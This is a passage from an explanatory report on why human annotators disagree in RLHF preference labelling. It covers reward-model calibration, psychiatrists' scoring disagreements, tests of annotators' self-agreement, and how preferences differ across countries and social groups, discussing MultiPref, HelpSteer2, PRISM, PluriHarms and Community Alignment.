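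| Compliance against refusal | Whether to do what the user asked | 5% | 4% |
| Capabilities | Whether to claim that the task is impossible | 4% | 4% |

One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response used 356 words to list factors to consider, and the other used 53 to say that it depends on the person. Another user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database. One response described itself as a robust server, while the other showed a command prompt and waited. Either could be what the user wanted. The zeros for HelpSteer2 are unsurprising, since Nvidia left out unsafe prompts.

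Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, and that over 75% are influenced by factors such as verbosity, complexity or an unclear prompt. The evidence for this is indirect, though the examples make it plausible. The researchers inferred the causes by examining the pairs, and they could easily see a large difference in length whether or not it affected anyone's choice. They report no matching analysis of pairs where annotators agreed. If those pairs differ in length just as often, length may explain less than the table suggests. The three researchers also agreed only moderately about the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

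### Reward models and divided opinion

A reward model should ideally give the preferred response a high probability when annotators agree and a probability near 0.5 when they are split. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on the majority's choice for each MultiPref pair and measured the probability it gave to whichever response it scored higher. On new pairs, the average was about the same where annotators diverged (0.798) as where they agreed (0.786). It fell to 0.66 on pairs that most annotators had called ties, so the model's probabilities partly reflected how similar two responses were in quality, but not whether people disagreed about them.

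This is probably because the two answers in a divided pair are often very different. The two necklace answers differ so much in length that a reward model that scores long answers even modestly higher could give the longer one a much higher score. The model has no separate way to represent that some people dislike long answers.

The researchers also trained the model on every individual label instead of the majority's choice. Its average probability on agreed pairs fell to 0.67, but it still treated divided pairs much like agreed ones. Given one agreed pair and one strongly divided pair, a developer who guessed that the divided pair was the one with the smaller difference in reward would be right 44% of the time, slightly less often than by chance. A regression model trained on average HelpSteer2 scores did somewhat better, putting the two responses 1.57 points apart on agreed pairs and 1.22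 points apart on divided ones.

RLHF then rewards the policy for following the majority's preference about as strongly when a sizeable minority objects as when nobody does. Zhang and colleagues found the same problem when a language model judged the responses. The model picked a winner in 73.1% of the MultiPref pairs on which annotators agreed and 73.8% of those on which they diverged.

They also looked for prompts likely to divide people in WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges the responses. Of the 50 prompts they found most divisive, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and the judge preferred the complying response every time. In six cases a model had asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and its response lost in five of them. These numbers are small, but they suggest that training a model to ask questions or refuse in disputed cases may by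 itself lower its benchmark scores.

### Whether expertise cures disagreement

If annotators disagree because they know too little, experts should agree more. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) examined how far experts agree about mental health, where mistakes can be fatal. They wrote prompts about problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and eating disorders, and collected 360 responses from four language models. After practising together with the scoring guide for 90 minutes, three psychiatrists separately scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written it.

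The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses rather than from the raters or random error. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight qualities, all below 0.40, a common cutoff for poor reliability. The psychiatrists agreed least about boundaries, meaning how clearly a response explained the limits of what an AI can do, where alpha was −0.203, clearly worse than chance. Alpha was also slightly below zero for three other qualities, but by too little to rule out chance agreement.

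Interviews explained the result for boundaries. One psychiatrist gave a high score only if the response reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. A second psychiatrist was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The first psychiatrist gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that the second gave a 4. Both understood the task, and Jafari and colleagues consider both positions clinically defensible.

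The psychiatrists also had different general priorities. One looked first for anything that could hurt the user, another asked whether the response would encourage the user to seek help, and the third stressed the user's culture and circumstances. One of them said that there is no objective test for a good response.

According to the paper's abstract, the psychiatrists disagreed most about responses on suicide and self-harm, but its results show marginally more disagreement about responses on hallucinations. The differences between topics are also modest. Scores for responses about suicidal thoughts deviated from their average by 0.60 points, compared with 0.46 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, the topic with the least disagreement.

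Reliability is low partly because the psychiatrists scored responses instead of comparing them. If one psychiatrist always scores two points lower than another, alpha can be negative even though both would rank any two responses the same way. In RLHF based on comparisons, that difference in strictness would disappear. However, a psychiatrist who gives nearly every response a 2 for boundaries would have no preference between most pairs on that quality, so comparisons wouldn't produce real agreement either.

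Three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, can't represent their profession, and Jafari and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof. Each psychiatrist scored each response only once, so the study can't separate disagreement between psychiatrists from inconsistency in each one's own scoring. Agreement may also be unusually hard to reach in mental health. In trials of the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, kappas ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 across conditions, even though the clinicians were assessing actual patients.

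Expertise can still prevent mistakes. Liu and colleagues' reward models, for example, improved when annotators had tools for checking facts and code. In *HumanAgencyBench*, the researchers usually sided with OpenAI's o3 model when it disagreed with their crowdworkers, and they suspect that the workers lacked knowledge or time. But OpenAI's summarisation researchers, who had written the instructions for their annotators, agreed with one another only about as often as the annotators did. Expertise can help someone spot a wrong dose, but it doesn't alone settle how much weight to give caution, warmth or brevity.

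### Telling errors, unclear instructions and real differences apart

A developer can't tell from agreement rates alone why annotators disagree, but can find out by changing the conditions and seeing whether the disagreement remains. The most direct test for errors is to include pairs with a known answer, such as two responses that differ only in whether a date is correct. Scale AI, the vendor for Ziegler and colleagues, mixed items the researchers had already labelled into the real work and used them to estimate each worker's reliability. This works well for facts, but on matters of taste it would mark an annotator as unreliable for disagreeing with the researchers. Developers can also detect careless choices by showing annotators the same pair again later.

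A developer can test whether the instructions cause disagreement by rewriting them and collecting new labels for the same pairs. In *Safe RLHF*, agreement rose from 61.65% on an overall question to 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when workers were asked about the two separately. The overall question had probably left workers to decide for themselves how to balance the two. With separate questions, the developer has to decide that instead, as with Anthropic's separate tasks.

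Dsouza and Kovatchev had the same students score responses one at a time and also compare them in pairs. Overall agreement was similar in the two formats, but the pairs with the largest disagreements were mostly different. The researchers conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the responses. Their evidence is weak because only two students judged each item. Even if people are evenly split on a pair, two of them will agree half the time, so a pair can easily look divisive in one format and not in the other by chance.

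Real disagreements should remain after annotators have seen the facts and understood the question. To test this, a developer can ask two annotators who disagree to write down their reasons, show each the other's reasons, and let both choose again in private so that neither feels pressured to give in.

Suppose two annotators disagree about an answer on how to stop taking an antidepressant. If one overlooked a wrong dose and changes her choice after noticing it, her first label was an error. If one judged accuracy and the other tone, the instructions were unclear. If they agree on the facts and the rules but still differ on how firmly the answer should urge the user to see a doctor, a third or fourth label won't resolve the disagreement.

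Patterns across many pairs can also help explain why annotators disagree. The strict psychiatrist's scores for boundaries, for example, would be hard to explain by random slips. But consistency alone doesn't prove that an annotator has a considered preference, because someone who always picks the longer response without reading it is also consistent. The developer still needs to ask for reasons.

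### Noise or information

Developers who treat disagreement as noise assume that one response in each pair is better and that dissenting labels are mostly mistakes. They either collect one label per pair and rely on a large dataset to even out the errors, or they take the majority's choice. The summarising project is good evidence for this approach. Stiennon and colleagues found that removing labels generally made their reward models less accurate. Labels that annotators had been unsure about were less useful than the others but still better to keep, and leaving out annotators who often disagreed with the researchers didn't help. The researchers therefore usually paid for one label on each of many comparisons instead of several labels on fewer.

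There is also a practical argument for following the majority. Every answer has to have some length, so if most users prefer longer answers, a developer who can't tell users apart will please more people by giving everyone longer ones.

The argument for treating disagreement as information is strongest where people have reasons for their choices. If one psychiatrist scores a response 4 and another scores it 2, the average of 3 represents a standard that neither holds. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging is a policy choice, because it determines which mistakes a system makes and who bears the risk. They doubt that more discussion would solve the problem, since it might only produce conformity. Developers can instead keep the individual scores and treat disagreement as a warning, for example by having a person review the responses on which experts differ most.

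Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, distinguish errors, such as a careless click or a misread instruction, from legitimate variation. They argue that developers should preserve legitimate variation as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German), whether or not it improves a model. They compare this to a court that issues one binding ruling but also records the dissenting opinions. They acknowledge that preserving variation costs more and that separating it from error is difficult in practice. That difficulty is a serious problem for their proposal, because a dataset that keeps all disagreement also keeps the errors.

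Each approach is reasonable for some pairs. When two responses differ in whether a drug dose is correct, dissent is almost certainly an error, and the developer should correct it. When they differ in length, format or how readily they refuse, much of the dissent probably reflects real differences in preference. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 contain both kinds of pairs, so a single rule for a whole dataset will be wrong for part of it.

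A developer can decide this after collecting the data if they keep the individual labels, which can't be recovered from a majority. The main expense is having more than one person judge each pair, and keeping their labels afterward costs almost nothing. Nvidia has since released the individual labels for HelpSteer2. Many developers don't publish even basic agreement figures. Jafari and colleagues cite a 2023 review of major RLHF papers, most of which gave no agreement statistics in their descriptions of methods.

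## Testing whether annotators agree with themselves

When two annotators choose opposite responses, they may both have firm opinions, or they may both be undecided and might choose differently next week. Measuring agreement between annotators can't distinguish these cases. Measuring self-agreement can help, because it shows how often an annotator gives the same judgement when she sees the same item again.

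InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If each annotator, shown the same comparisons again, would have made the same choice only 73% of the time, inconsistency alone could explain all their disagreement. If each would have repeated every choice, the disagreement would come entirely from lasting differences between annotators. OpenAI published no figure for self-agreement, so outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

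### Four checks

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should find out whether labels reflect real preferences before working out how to combine them. They describe four checks:

| Check | What the annotator judges | What a changed answer may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The same item, some time later | She had no opinion to repeat |
| Wording | The same request in different words | She formed her opinion from surface details |
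| Order | The same two responses with their positions swapped | She read carelessly or favours one position |
| Related items | Another item that involves the same value | She has no settled view on that value |

An annotator can pass all four tests and still misunderstand the task. If she takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant "emotionally supportive", she may give the same wrong answer every time.

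Memory can also inflate self-agreement. *FiRE* (2026), a study of machine translation, did not test people for order effects because annotators might remember the sentences or their earlier judgements.

### Answers without settled opinions

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people were surveyed more than once, their answers to the same political questions were only weakly related on several issues. Many of them apparently had no opinion but answered anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues explain that people may do this to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that adding a "don't know" option can change a survey's results dramatically. Annotators who must choose between two responses don't have that option.

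In 1995 the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often construct a preference while answering, using whatever considerations come to mind. For example, someone may choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the bet she rejected. Annotators may be similarly inconsistent when they judge model responses. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that ratings and rankings of the same responses contradicted each other in about 60% of cases. People called the responses equal in 31% of rankings and 41% of ratings, so many of the contradictions may involve ties. The figure also doesn't show that individual annotators contradicted themselves, since different people may have supplied the ratings and the rankings.

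Ghafouri and colleagues don't claim that all RLHF labels are like answers to Converse's questions. Comparing two actual responses is often easier than judging an abstract policy, and people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. Even a preference formed on the spot can be useful. An annotator who would choose response A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for it, and a developer can reasonably train on that.

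### Inconsistent ratings in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' responses, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful prompts were. Both use scales of about 100 points. The researchers used a language model to find prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated. They called a pair of ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points, which is about one standard deviation of the differences in each dataset.

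By this standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. But the prompts in a pair were only similar, and in 71 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, the responses were different too. A person can sensibly score a good answer 80 and a bad answer to the same question 40.

The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. All 673 pairs of ratings come from seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers considered only three of those prompt pairs equivalent. In the other four, they judged one prompt more harmful, for example because it asked for a more graphic story about children abusing a cat. Based on their published percentages, annotators scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases. The researchers later classified these cases as consistent.

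The three equivalent pairs are a better test of how wording affects scores. An annotator's two scores were within 15 points of each other in 71% of 281 cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate its boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

Large differences were much more common for this pair (24%) than for two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives (5%). On average, annotators scored the first reactor prompt 15 points higher than the second. Either the wording shifted many annotators' scores in the same direction, or the annotators saw a real difference that the researchers had dismissed. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

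PRISM also contains some true repeats, where one person scored the same response from the same model to the same prompt more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues took the 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points and classified them by likely cause.

| Likely cause | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Opinion formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
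| Confusion or inattention | 4 | A response that only repeated the prompt | 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled opinion | 1 | Agreement that someone who leads an insurrection can't be a good person | 63 and 85 |

The researchers chose these cases because they were inconsistent, so the table doesn't show that people lack an opinion in 57% of all ratings. They also don't report how many true repeats received similar scores, which we would need to calculate self-agreement.

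The causes also depend partly on how the researchers defined them. They put all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges under "no opinion" because they could think of no reason to prefer one score to another. But someone who scored the greeting 10 might have been bored with it, or seen a better one next to it. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they are interpreting the scores and that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently.

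### Why the pooled and personal rates differ

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs, but only 20% of all pairs were inconsistent. Both figures can be true if people rate different numbers of pairs. Suppose one person rates 80 pairs and is inconsistent on 8, while four others each rate 5 pairs and are inconsistent on 3. Together, the five are inconsistent on 20 of 100 pairs, but the median person is inconsistent on 60%.

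More likely, the 20% comes from the 683 pairs and the median of 56% from a much larger set. In a robustness check with the same similarity threshold, the researchers list 43,933 PRISM pairs, of which 55% are inconsistent. PRISM asked people to score competing responses to the same prompt, so the larger set may include many responses that they were supposed to tell apart. The 56% is therefore poor evidence that a typical annotator contradicts herself more than half the time.

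### The effect on harm labels

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the most inconsistent PluriHarms annotators flipped the majority's judgement of harmfulness on 18.6% of prompts. This result uses a different measure of inconsistency. The researchers grouped prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of her scores within a theme ÷ average variance of random sets of her scores

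A ratio near 1 means an annotator's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Most people's ratios were below 1, which suggests that their judgements had some structure.

But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in harm. An annotator who scores a request for help avoiding self-injury at 5 and a request for ways to cause it at 95 is making a sensible distinction, yet gets a higher ratio, and so is rated less consistent, than one who scores both near 100. This may partly explain why the more "consistent" half of annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average.

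To test the effect on labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took the majority's view, with 50 as the cutoff for harmful. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the label on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it on 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 flips is about 11%. The reported 18.6% seems to be the sum of both counts.

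Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many labels would flip if they removed half the annotators at random, which could also change some close votes. A changed label also isn't necessarily a better one. They say it is still an open question whether filtering or weighting annotators this way improves a reward model.

### Repeating comparisons

PRISM and PluriHarms contain ratings, but RLHF usually depends on comparisons. An annotator who becomes stricter may rate two responses lower than before and still prefer the same one. The most relevant test is therefore to show annotators the same two responses again.

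*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of whether annotators repeat their own choices. Participants compared two answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT. A model had written one answer using facts about the participant and the other without them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases, or 68%.

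Participants agreed with themselves 74% of the time when they had first called a response much better and 59% of the time when they had called it slightly better. With so few pairs, this gap could be due to chance, although it is in the expected direction. The researchers then used only the strong preferences to test their reward model. Participants could also call the responses about the same, so some of the 24 changed judgements may not have been full reversals.

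If an annotator picks her usual favourite with the same probability each time and agrees with herself 68% of the time, that probability is 0.8. A fifth of her labels would then go against her usual choice. Random reversals at that rate can roughly halve the difference between two rewards, as in the earlier example.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) found a similar effect by reversing some of Anthropic's labels before training reward models on them. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved the average difference in reward for one model, and reversing 33% halved it for a larger one. Reversing 10% lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so an accuracy test could easily miss the problem.

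Other evidence suggests much higher self-agreement. *PARIKSHA* (2024), which compared models in several languages, repeated a random 10% of comparisons with the order of the responses swapped, and annotators gave the same verdict over 90% of the time on average. Some of the responses were gibberish or contained invented facts, so many of the choices were probably easy. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) also found that annotators' judgments were highly stable after a substantial delay, but they were judging how similar two responses were, not which was better. Self-agreement depends on the task, so a developer can't assume that either 68% or 90% applies to its own data.

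Checking earlier answers can also reduce disagreement between annotators. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators labelled whether one sentence follows from another, then reviewed their own labels and explanations. Agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after the researchers discarded the labels that annotators rejected when reviewing their own work. Some of the original disagreement therefore came from mistakes that annotators could recognise.

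### Order, awareness and fatigue

The *PARIKSHA* result suggests that order has little effect on most human choices. Wang and colleagues also consider the 5.1-point gap between positions in Nvidia's data small compared with the 25% to 75% reported for language-model judges. Order may explain only part of that 5.1-point gap.

Wu tested whether annotators notice when someone changes their choice. Fifty people compared responses from Anthropic's dataset and explained some of their choices on a separate page. Four times per person, the page showed the response they had rejected as the one they had selected. They failed to object in 91% of the 200 cases, and 39 people missed all four swaps. One person had picked an answer that linked Lucifer to Venus as the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the swapped answer, which called Lucifer a planet.

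These people might still have chosen the same responses a second time, so the experiment doesn't measure self-agreement. The page also showed only one response, without the label A or B. But the result weakens the common check of asking annotators for reasons to separate considered preferences from careless ones, because annotators may fluently defend a choice they never made.

Judgements may also change as people tire. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three annotators who labelled the sentiment of texts in batches. At first they gave the same label about 1.4 or 1.5 times in a row on average. By the sixth and seventh batches, the average run had risen to between 1.7 and 1.9, and agreement between annotators had fallen. The researchers suspect that people were labelling without much thought. However, the trend was clear for only two of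 the three annotators, and batches with more texts of one sentiment would also produce longer runs.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that similar changes in an annotator's state could systematically distort comparisons and carry over into the reward model. The hypothesis is reasonable, but it needs a test in which the same people judge the same pairs early and late in a shift.

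### Inattention and averaging

One objection to Ghafouri and colleagues is that their annotators weren't paying attention. The researchers reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and answer unambiguous items consistently, though they give no figures for this. They also argue that random carelessness wouldn't depend on wording and subject, as the annotators' inconsistencies did. But a tired annotator may struggle more with technical language about reactors than with a question about a banker's degree, so inattention could still explain part of the pattern.

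Another objection is that inconsistencies average out in a large dataset. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that some are systematic, and more data won't remove errors that tend in the same direction. But their main evidence for systematic errors is the 13.2-point difference, which depends on the questionable measure of variation within themes.

Averages can be stable. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which studied preferences about advertising in model responses, repeatedly split its human judgements into random halves. The preferences estimated from the two halves matched closely, with a reliability of about 0.97. But both halves came from people using the same interface, so any bias the interface caused would appear in both.

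### A check with 50 pairs

A developer can measure self-agreement in its own data by showing each annotator some comparisons twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, preferably in a different session and with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 labels at 50 cents each adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

Suppose a developer picks 50 pairs at random, shows them to the same annotator a few days later with the responses swapped, and finds that she makes the same choice on 40. Her self-agreement is 80%, with a 95% margin of error of

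1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 50) = 0.11

or about 11 percentage points. Her true rate is therefore probably between 69% and 91%. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that 15 to 20 repeats are enough to judge one annotator, but with 20 the margin would be about 18 points. That could identify someone who chooses at random, but not separate a good annotator from a mediocre one. If the 50 repeats come from several people, the margin for the team is somewhat wider than 11 points, because one person's choices tend to resemble one another.

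Swapping the responses also tests for order effects. An annotator who changes her choice after the swap has picked the same position twice. If the ten changes were random, about half should favour each position. Nine or more would favour the same one only about 2% of the time, so that result would suggest she tends to pick that position.

Some projects already use repeats to decide whose judgements count most. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark for robots' social behaviour, repeats 20 of its 1,800 scenarios and gives more weight to participants whose answers stay the same. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) calculates that repeats can measure an annotator's quality more precisely than expert checks can, as long as diligent annotators rarely contradict themselves. But they may do so more often when two responses are about equally good, and weighting by self-agreement could then penalise people for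 being honestly undecided.

The developer should also compare self-agreement with agreement between annotators on the same pairs. People who share the same preferences and are equally inconsistent should agree with one another about as often as with themselves. If annotators repeat 80% of their own choices but agree with one another on only 60% of pairs, inconsistency is unlikely to explain all of their disagreement, and some of them probably have different preferences.

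## How preferences differ between countries and social groups

If annotators have lasting differences in preference, a reward model will depend on whom the developer hires. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on the judgements of about 40 people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, which researchers still use, came from 115 people. They made an average of nearly 1,500 comparisons each, all in English, while people all over the world use the resulting assistants.

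A small pool of labelers causes problems only if the people it leaves out would judge responses differently. Labelers from any one country could check arithmetic for everyone, but they might be a poor guide to how an assistant should answer someone asking whether to move an ageing parent into a care home.

### Datasets that record who made each judgement

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains safety judgements of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. The first set has 990 conversations, and 173 raters in the United States and India each judged some of them. The second has 350, all of which were judged by 123 Americans for harm, bias, misinformation, political content and policy violations. For the second set, the researchers aimed to recruit ten people in each of 12 combinations of age group and ethnicity. They later removed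 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104.

Most projects have three to five raters per conversation, too few to compare groups. Aroyo and colleagues had 104 raters per conversation, so they could measure how much people of the same ethnicity agreed. On a measure of reliability, Latine raters, those of Latin American background, agreed significantly more than other groups. But when the researchers counted how many people chose the most popular answer, White raters agreed most and multiracial raters least. The results can differ because reliability measures usually correct for the agreement expected by chance.

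The groups are also small, so results for any single conversation are imprecise. With 20 people in a group, the share who call a conversation unsafe has a margin of error of up to 22 percentage points. Differences that recur across many conversations are more reliable.

The PRISM dataset covers far more countries. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to 21 language models. They asked each participant to have two conversations about anything, two about a topic related to their values, and two about a topic that divides their community. Participants scored the responses with a slider that hid the number. Every score is linked to the participant's age, religion, education and other details, and to a short description of what matters to them.

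Before the conversations, participants rated how important various qualities were in a language model. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89 out of 100, and most people agreed about them. Matching values averaged only 54, with answers spread across the scale. People therefore differ about whether a model should reflect particular values at all, as well as which ones.

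People's backgrounds had some influence on the subjects they raised, but people of many backgrounds wrote prompts on every subject. The type of conversation also affected which subjects they raised, which suggests that a developer who wants prompts about disputed values has to ask for them.

Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is still disproportionately White, Western and educated, and that everyone in it speaks English. Participants also wrote their own prompts, so usually only one person scored each set of responses. If Brazilians gave lower scores than Britons, the reason could be differences in their questions, the answers they received or their standards. Comparing countries properly requires showing people in each country the same responses.

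### Five countries and 21 models

Zhang and colleagues collected preferences from 15,000 people. Their team, mostly at Meta, is separate from the one that studied diverging preferences. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and professional translators put them into the local languages. Each participant saw 20 prompts and chose one of four responses to each.

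Three of the responses differed in their values, and the fourth was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 model. For most prompts, the differences followed one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from the World Values Survey, which covers many countries:

- Traditional against secular-rational values, meaning religion and custom against reason and social change.
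- Survival against self-expression values, meaning economic and physical security against personal autonomy.

Participants chose between three responses, one leaning towards each end of a value dimension and one balanced. Their score on a dimension was the average of their choices, with 0 for a traditional or survival response, 0.5 for a balanced one and 1 for a secular-rational or self-expression one. Scores centred on "balanced" in all five countries, but a substantial number of people fell into each of the four combinations of values, so country alone would be a poor guide to what any one person wanted.

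Some of this spread is chance, because each score depends on few choices. About 70% of the prompts concerned these two dimensions, so each person made roughly seven choices per dimension. The main analysis also drops every case in which someone chose the Llama answer. Even if people chose at random among the other three responses, an average of seven choices would have a standard deviation of 0.15.

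The researchers then gave the prompts to 21 models and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judge which way each response leaned. GPT-4o was right 80% to 91% of the time on responses the researchers had written. In English, all 21 models leaned almost entirely toward secular-rational and self-expression values. The tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented responses in Hindi.

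The study's best-known result is that the models' English responses matched only 41% of people's preference scores. Zhang and colleagues took the lowest model score on each dimension and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. This method counts someone just below one cutoff as unmatched and someone far more secular than any model as matched. If the two dimensions were unrelated, 64% of people passing each cutoff would produce 41% (0.64 × 0.64). The figure therefore doesn't mean that 59% of people disliked the models' responses. The calculation also ignores how often people chose the Llama answer, which would show more directly whether they liked what models normally write. The finding that all 21 models leaned the same way is stronger than the percentage.

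### Responses that annotators never see

This shared leaning also affects the collection of new preferences. Suppose a user writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some annotators would prefer a reply that draws on the user's faith, and others a secular one. If the model produces only secular replies, both groups have to choose between those, and their labels contain no information about this difference, even if more annotators who are religious are hired.

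Zhang and colleagues measured how often a set of four responses included at least one with a given value. With ordinary sampling, where the model writes each response independently, only 15% of sets included a traditional response and 30% a survival-oriented one. If every response had the same probability p of being traditional, then

1 − (1 − p)⁴ = 0.15

which makes p about 4%. At that rate, a developer would need about 23 responses to have a 60% chance of including a traditional one. Making the model's choice of tokens more random did not reliably help, because different words can express the same values.

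The researchers instead asked one model to write all four responses together and to make them "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional response rose to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented one rose to 53%, although the request mentioned neither kind. When a model writes the responses in sequence, it can make each one differ from those before it. The researchers call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely.

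To see whether variety helps training, the researchers used PRISM's prompts with three sets of responses: independent samples from one Llama model, the original responses from 21 models, and responses from one model that was asked for variety. GPT-4o acted as the annotator and always chose the response closer to a particular value. The researchers then tried to teach two Llama models that value by several methods, including SFT and reinforcement learning. With either of the first two sets, the fine-tuned models beat the original models only about half the time, which is roughly chance. With the varied responses from one model, they won about 70% to 90% of the time.

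GPT-4o both labelled the data and judged the results, and unlike most people, it applied one value every time. The experiment shows that models can learn a preference for a value once the responses express it, but it doesn't show that real annotators are consistent enough to teach that preference. A model asked for diverse values may also write a caricature of religious advice that religious people would reject.

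Meta used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of human choices. Its annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education.

| | Anthropic's 2022 data | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

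The last row may matter most for studying disagreement, because researchers can use it to compare people's choices on the same prompt. The annotators came from the same five countries as the survey. About 2,200 of them form subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

### Ratings in the United States and Germany

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured how ratings differed between groups and then trained models on each group's ratings. They recruited 1,095 people, split about evenly between the United States and Germany. Each person read five responses to prompts about gender and rated them for toxicity, stereotyping, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness on a five-point scale. An uncensored model wrote the responses and was sometimes instructed to answer as an empathetic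 person or as a believer in patriarchy. About three people rated each of the 1,761 responses.

The researchers estimated the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant. For example, men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. The researchers report this as men rating responses 18% less toxic, which makes the difference sound larger than it is. The last column below converts the odds ratios into percentages by assuming that 40% of the comparison group agreed with a statement.

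| Group | Compared with | Statement about the response | Odds ratio | Would agree if 40% of the comparison group did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxic | 0.82 | 35% |
| Men | Women | Stereotyped | 0.79 | 35% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitive | 1.28 | 46% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotionally aware | 1.27 | 46% |
| Black participants | White participants | Sensitive | 1.58 | 51% |
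| Black participants | White participants | Emotionally aware | 1.44 | 49% |
| Aged 51 to 60 | Aged 18 to 30 | Helpful | 0.59 | 28% |

The study made 70 such comparisons, so three or four would probably pass the usual test of significance by chance alone. The table shows seven that passed, most of them comfortably. The two for conservatives are the least certain.

Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities. Both countries are wealthy and Western, so this is weak evidence about the rest of the world. But it does show that political or ethnic groups within a country can differ more from each other than Germans and Americans do.

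### Models trained on one group's ratings

Ali and colleagues trained seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from two contrasting groups. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to score the trained models' responses for toxicity and emotional awareness on scales from 0 to 1.

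Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings. On the same measure, models trained on White participants' ratings differed by 0.046 from those trained on Black participants' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. The same base models therefore behaved slightly differently depending on whose ratings they were trained on.

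GPT-4o-mini decided what counted as emotionally aware, and its standard may be closer to that of liberal and White participants, so the result doesn't show that they gave better feedback. GPT-4o-mini agreed with two human experts 85% of the time on 50 responses, but two experts can't represent the views of social groups that disagree. A fairer test would have members of each group judge both models.

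The researchers also tested how much detail to keep in the ratings. Training on the five-point scale reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for three points and 0.198 for two. They conclude that finer scales work better. However, they produced the coarser scales by merging the original answers, and the two-point version left out neutral ratings, so it also had less data. The experiment doesn't show what people would have answered if given only two options.

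Finally, they compared five ways of handling disagreement:

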